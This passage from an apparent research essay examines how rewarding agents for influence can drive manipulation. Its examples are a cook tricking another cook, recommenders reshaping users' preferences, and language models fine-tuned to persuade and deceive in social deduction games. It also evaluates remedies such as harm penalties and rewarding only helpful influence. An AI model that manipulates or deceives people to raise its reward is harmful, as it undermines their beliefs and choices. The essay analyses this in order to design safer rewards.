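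*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) studies games in which players argue about one another's hidden roles. The fine-tuned models were rated higher for influence and strategic correctness in a blinded evaluation. But the paper warns that rewarding persuasion may increase influence over behaviour without making the resulting beliefs truer, and it calls social influence a dual-use capability. It also notes that people may interpret confidence and deception differently from the models, so success in these games is weak evidence about influence over people.

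None of these studies rewards an agent for influence itself and then measures the harm to the agent it influences. A direct test could turn the two cooks' dilemma into a game where one action helps another agent and one harms it, and both change its behaviour by the same amount. Researchers could then vary the weight on influence in the first agent's reward and record the other agent's task reward.

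### Which remedies carry over

A path-specific objective removes a recommender's incentive to shift users' preferences, but the recommender can still earn clicks by matching existing tastes. By contrast, if designers cut the path from the influencer's action to the other agent's next action, the two sets of probabilities in the formula would be identical, so the influence reward would always be zero.

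They could instead treat only the other agent's internal state as delicate. They would still reward the influencer for an immediate response, but would score later steps as if the other agent's internal state had developed under some default action. The influencer would then gain nothing by making the other agent more obedient. This extension of the method is untested, and it would not discourage a false alarm that earns its whole reward at once.

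A shorter planning horizon has the same limitation. With a discount factor of zero, an agent has no reason to make another agent more responsive later, unless something else in training restores that reason, as selection did in Krueger and colleagues' game, where a learner plays against its own past action. But the influence reward arrives immediately, so a myopic agent can still get it by harmful means.

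A penalty for harming artificial agents should be easier to design than one for harming users. If the influenced agent has a fixed task reward, designers can run the game with and without the influencer and subtract any loss in that reward from the influencer's reward. They don't have to estimate hidden preferences or choose between earlier and later versions of the agent.

A related remedy is to reward only helpful influence. *PIMAEX* (2025) includes a term that multiplies an agent's influence by the reward the influenced agent receives. In the kitchen, if the second cook gains 1 point from a true warning and loses 1 from a trick, the warning earns 0.37 and the trick −0.37. Du and colleagues' method, PMIC, rewards mutual information associated with good collaboration and penalizes it when collaboration is poor. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language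 models* suggests narrower rewards for particular jobs. For instance, a tutor could earn a reward for identifying a misconception and giving an explanation that leads the learner to a correct answer.

These remedies need a trustworthy measure of what is good for the recipient. Cleanup and Harvest provide one, because the value of an apple is fixed. If the recipient is a person, designers would have to measure this with something like clicks or ratings, and the influencer could then increase its reward by changing what the person clicks on or rates highly. Multiplying influence by the recipient's reward would remove the incentive to trick the second cook, but with a human user it would recreate the recommender's incentive to make people easier to please.
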